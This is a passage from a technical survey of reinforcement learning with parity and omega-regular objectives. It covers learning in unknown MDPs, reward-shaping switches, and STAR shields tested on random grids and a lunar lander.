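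If the robot only had to succeed with probability 1, it could keep trying the gate and never use the backup. A finite-memory strategy could then get as close to a cost of 1 as desired. The stronger guarantee therefore adds almost 9 per step to a finite-memory controller's cost, only to cover an endless run of bad luck. Under the weaker requirement, the lowest cost can be found in polynomial time. Under the stronger one, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP and is at least as hard as solving parity games.

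### Learning in an unknown environment

A learning agent usually does not know the probabilities or rewards in advance. In *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018) study how well such an agent can do if it must meet a parity objective while it learns. They assume the agent knows which transitions are possible and a positive lower bound on their probabilities.

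Their simplest strategy explores at random for a while, estimates the model, and computes a policy with the best average reward. It then alternates between a long stretch of this policy and a short stretch of random exploration, which has some chance of reaching the winning priority. If the whole MDP is an end component whose highest priority is even, the strategy meets the objective with probability 1.

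To win on every play, the agent also checks whether its exploration has reached that priority. After too many failures in a row, it switches permanently to a strategy known to win. It can keep the total probability of this switch below any chosen *δ* > 0 by allowing more failures as time goes on.

The table gives the best guarantees for an MDP that is a single end component. Such an MDP is "partly good" if its highest priority is odd but it contains smaller components in which the agent can win.

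| Objective must hold | Component | Average reward the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| On every play | Good | The optimum, with probability at least 1 − *δ* |
| On every play | Partly good | Within *ε* of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − *δ* |
| With probability 1 | Good | The optimum, with probability 1; with finite memory, within *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* |
| With probability 1 | Partly good | Within *ε* of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − *δ* |

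In each row, the optimum is the best average that a strategy meeting the same objective could approach if it knew the model. The partly good case is harder because the agent has to stop comparing its options. Suppose a laboratory separates two wings of a building, and the robot may cross it only a finite number of times. The robot can inspect both wings a few times but must then settle in one, even though its estimates may be wrong. In a good component, it can keep testing its estimates forever.

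These guarantees can take a long time to achieve, since the bound on exploration is exponential in the number of states. They also depend on assumptions about the model. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) cites a proof that if the transition probabilities are unknown, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal result with high probability after a bounded amount of learning, for either temporal-logic objectives or average reward. Křetínský and colleagues avoid this problem with their lower bound on the probabilities, which rules out transitions too rare to detect.

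They also warn that converting a parity game to a safety game, as Bernet and colleagues do, can leave a learner arbitrarily far from the optimum. The two-state robot is a clear example, since that construction allows it no loops.

Kazemi and colleagues do without a model. They build the objective into the reward, so that an ordinary average-reward algorithm can learn to meet it in a single run without resets. They add a switch the agent can observe. While the switch is off, the agent receives its normal reward. At each step the switch turns on with probability *β*, and the agent then receives a penalty on every step until it makes progress towards the objective, which for the robot means charging. The agent can also turn the switch off without charging, but the penalty for that is much larger.

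If every state can be reached from every other, a small enough *β* and a large enough penalty make the best policy meet the objective with probability 1 and earn within *ε* of the optimal reward. This guarantee applies to the policy that learning converges to, and the agent is not forced to visit the goal during training.

To reach the optimum exactly, Kazemi and colleagues let *β* fall to 0 over time. Their theorem allows any sequence that tends to 0, but this is too broad because *β* can fall too fast, just as exploration can. If *β* is 1/(*t* + 1)² at step *t*, a robot that charges only when the switch is on eventually stops charging. With *β* = 1/(*t* + 1), it keeps charging, and its average reward still tends to 1. In their experiments, the agent met the objective with probability 1 in all seven case studies. In the case based on the two-state example, it earned 0.999 when the optimum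 was 1.

### Robots on a grid

Anand and colleagues tested how much reward a robot loses when shielded by a STAR, using 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells and walls between some cells. In each grid, they computed a policy that maximized average reward, then added the objective of visiting a goal region infinitely often. In 194 grids the goal was close to the cells with rewards (10% to 20% of the grid's side away), and in the other 189 it was far away (70% to 90%). They ran each shielded robot for 100,000 steps from a random start and recorded its reward and visits to the goal.

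For comparison, they also made the original policy more random without directing it toward the goal. The robot still visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1, but it wanders around the whole grid and finds the goal by chance. At similar levels of reward, the robot with the STAR visited the goal much more often. A designer who accepted a lower reward could make visits very frequent with a STAR, but their frequency stayed low however much randomness was added to the original policy.

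The two-state example cannot show this difference, because the robot has nowhere to wander and each visit, planned or not, reduces its reward by 2. On a grid, a direct trip to a goal *d* cells away takes about 2*d* steps, and wandering usually takes much longer.

Raising *γ* led to more visits to the goal and less reward, and both effects were stronger when the goal was far away. For a rough estimate of how distance affects the loss, suppose the robot earns 1 per step in the reward region of a 10 × 10 grid and visits the goal once every 100 steps. The trips take up 2% to 4% of its time if the goal is one or two cells away, and 14% to 18% if it is seven to nine cells away. A designer who wants to limit the loss to a fixed share of the reward therefore has to choose a smaller *γ* for a distant goal.

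Anand and colleagues did not test policies trained for discounted reward, because such policies are too easy to shield. An operator can keep *γ* very low at the start, when rewards count most, and raise it later.

The experiment supports directing the robot to its goal, but gives weaker evidence that a STAR is the best way to do it. Anand and colleagues could not compare a STAR with the two closest existing shields because the tools were not accessible. A stronger baseline than extra randomness would have been a schedule in which the robot repeatedly follows its policy for *K* steps and then takes the shortest route to the goal. A STAR may do worse than this schedule on a large grid, because its template has a separate live-group, with its own counter, for each layer around the goal. A robot that has finally been pushed one layer inward may turn back before the next counter has risen.

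They also applied a STAR to a simulated lunar lander. Its original policy landed safely, but not always on the landing pad, and the shield was meant to make it land there. They provide recordings with and without the shield, but no success rates or rewards. The experiment therefore shows that the method can run on a continuous system divided into grid cells, but not how much reward is lost with the shield. The theorems would apply only if the grid correctly described how the lander can move.

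### Training with the shield on

A STAR interrupts a policy that learned without it, so the policy cannot plan for the interruptions. Suppose the two-state robot earns a reward of 1 per step of work during the day and nothing at night. If it learns under a rule that it must never go more than a day between charges, it can do all its charging at night and lose no reward. A STAR added after learning ignores the reward, so it may send the robot to charge during the day, when it could be earning reward by working.

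Training under a shield that forces progress could therefore reduce the amount of lost reward, but there is little evidence on how such a shield affects learning. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* measured rewards throughout training, but its shields enforce only safety. In the Minepump experiment of Georgescu and colleagues, agents averaged −807 during training with the adaptive shield and −883 without a shield. That shield keeps progress possible but does not force it, so the improvement does not show how much reward agents would lose under a shield that does.

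The closest measurement comes from Wen and colleagues' 3 × 3 grid, where agents learned under fixed limits. But those agents could observe the counter, and the game was small enough to learn with a table of values, so the result may not hold for neural networks or for agents that cannot see the shield's memory.

For such an agent, the same action in the same state would sometimes work, and sometimes the shield would replace it for no visible reason. This could slow learning. The agent could also come to depend on the shield. For example, a robot that the shield always sends to its charger has no reason to learn to go there by itself. On the other hand, forced visits could help an agent that would otherwise settle for a poor policy, like the one in Carr and colleagues' experiments that stayed in a safe corner. An experiment could separate these effects by training agents with a STAR, with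 a fixed schedule and with no shield, then measuring reward and goal visits with the shield on and after removing it.
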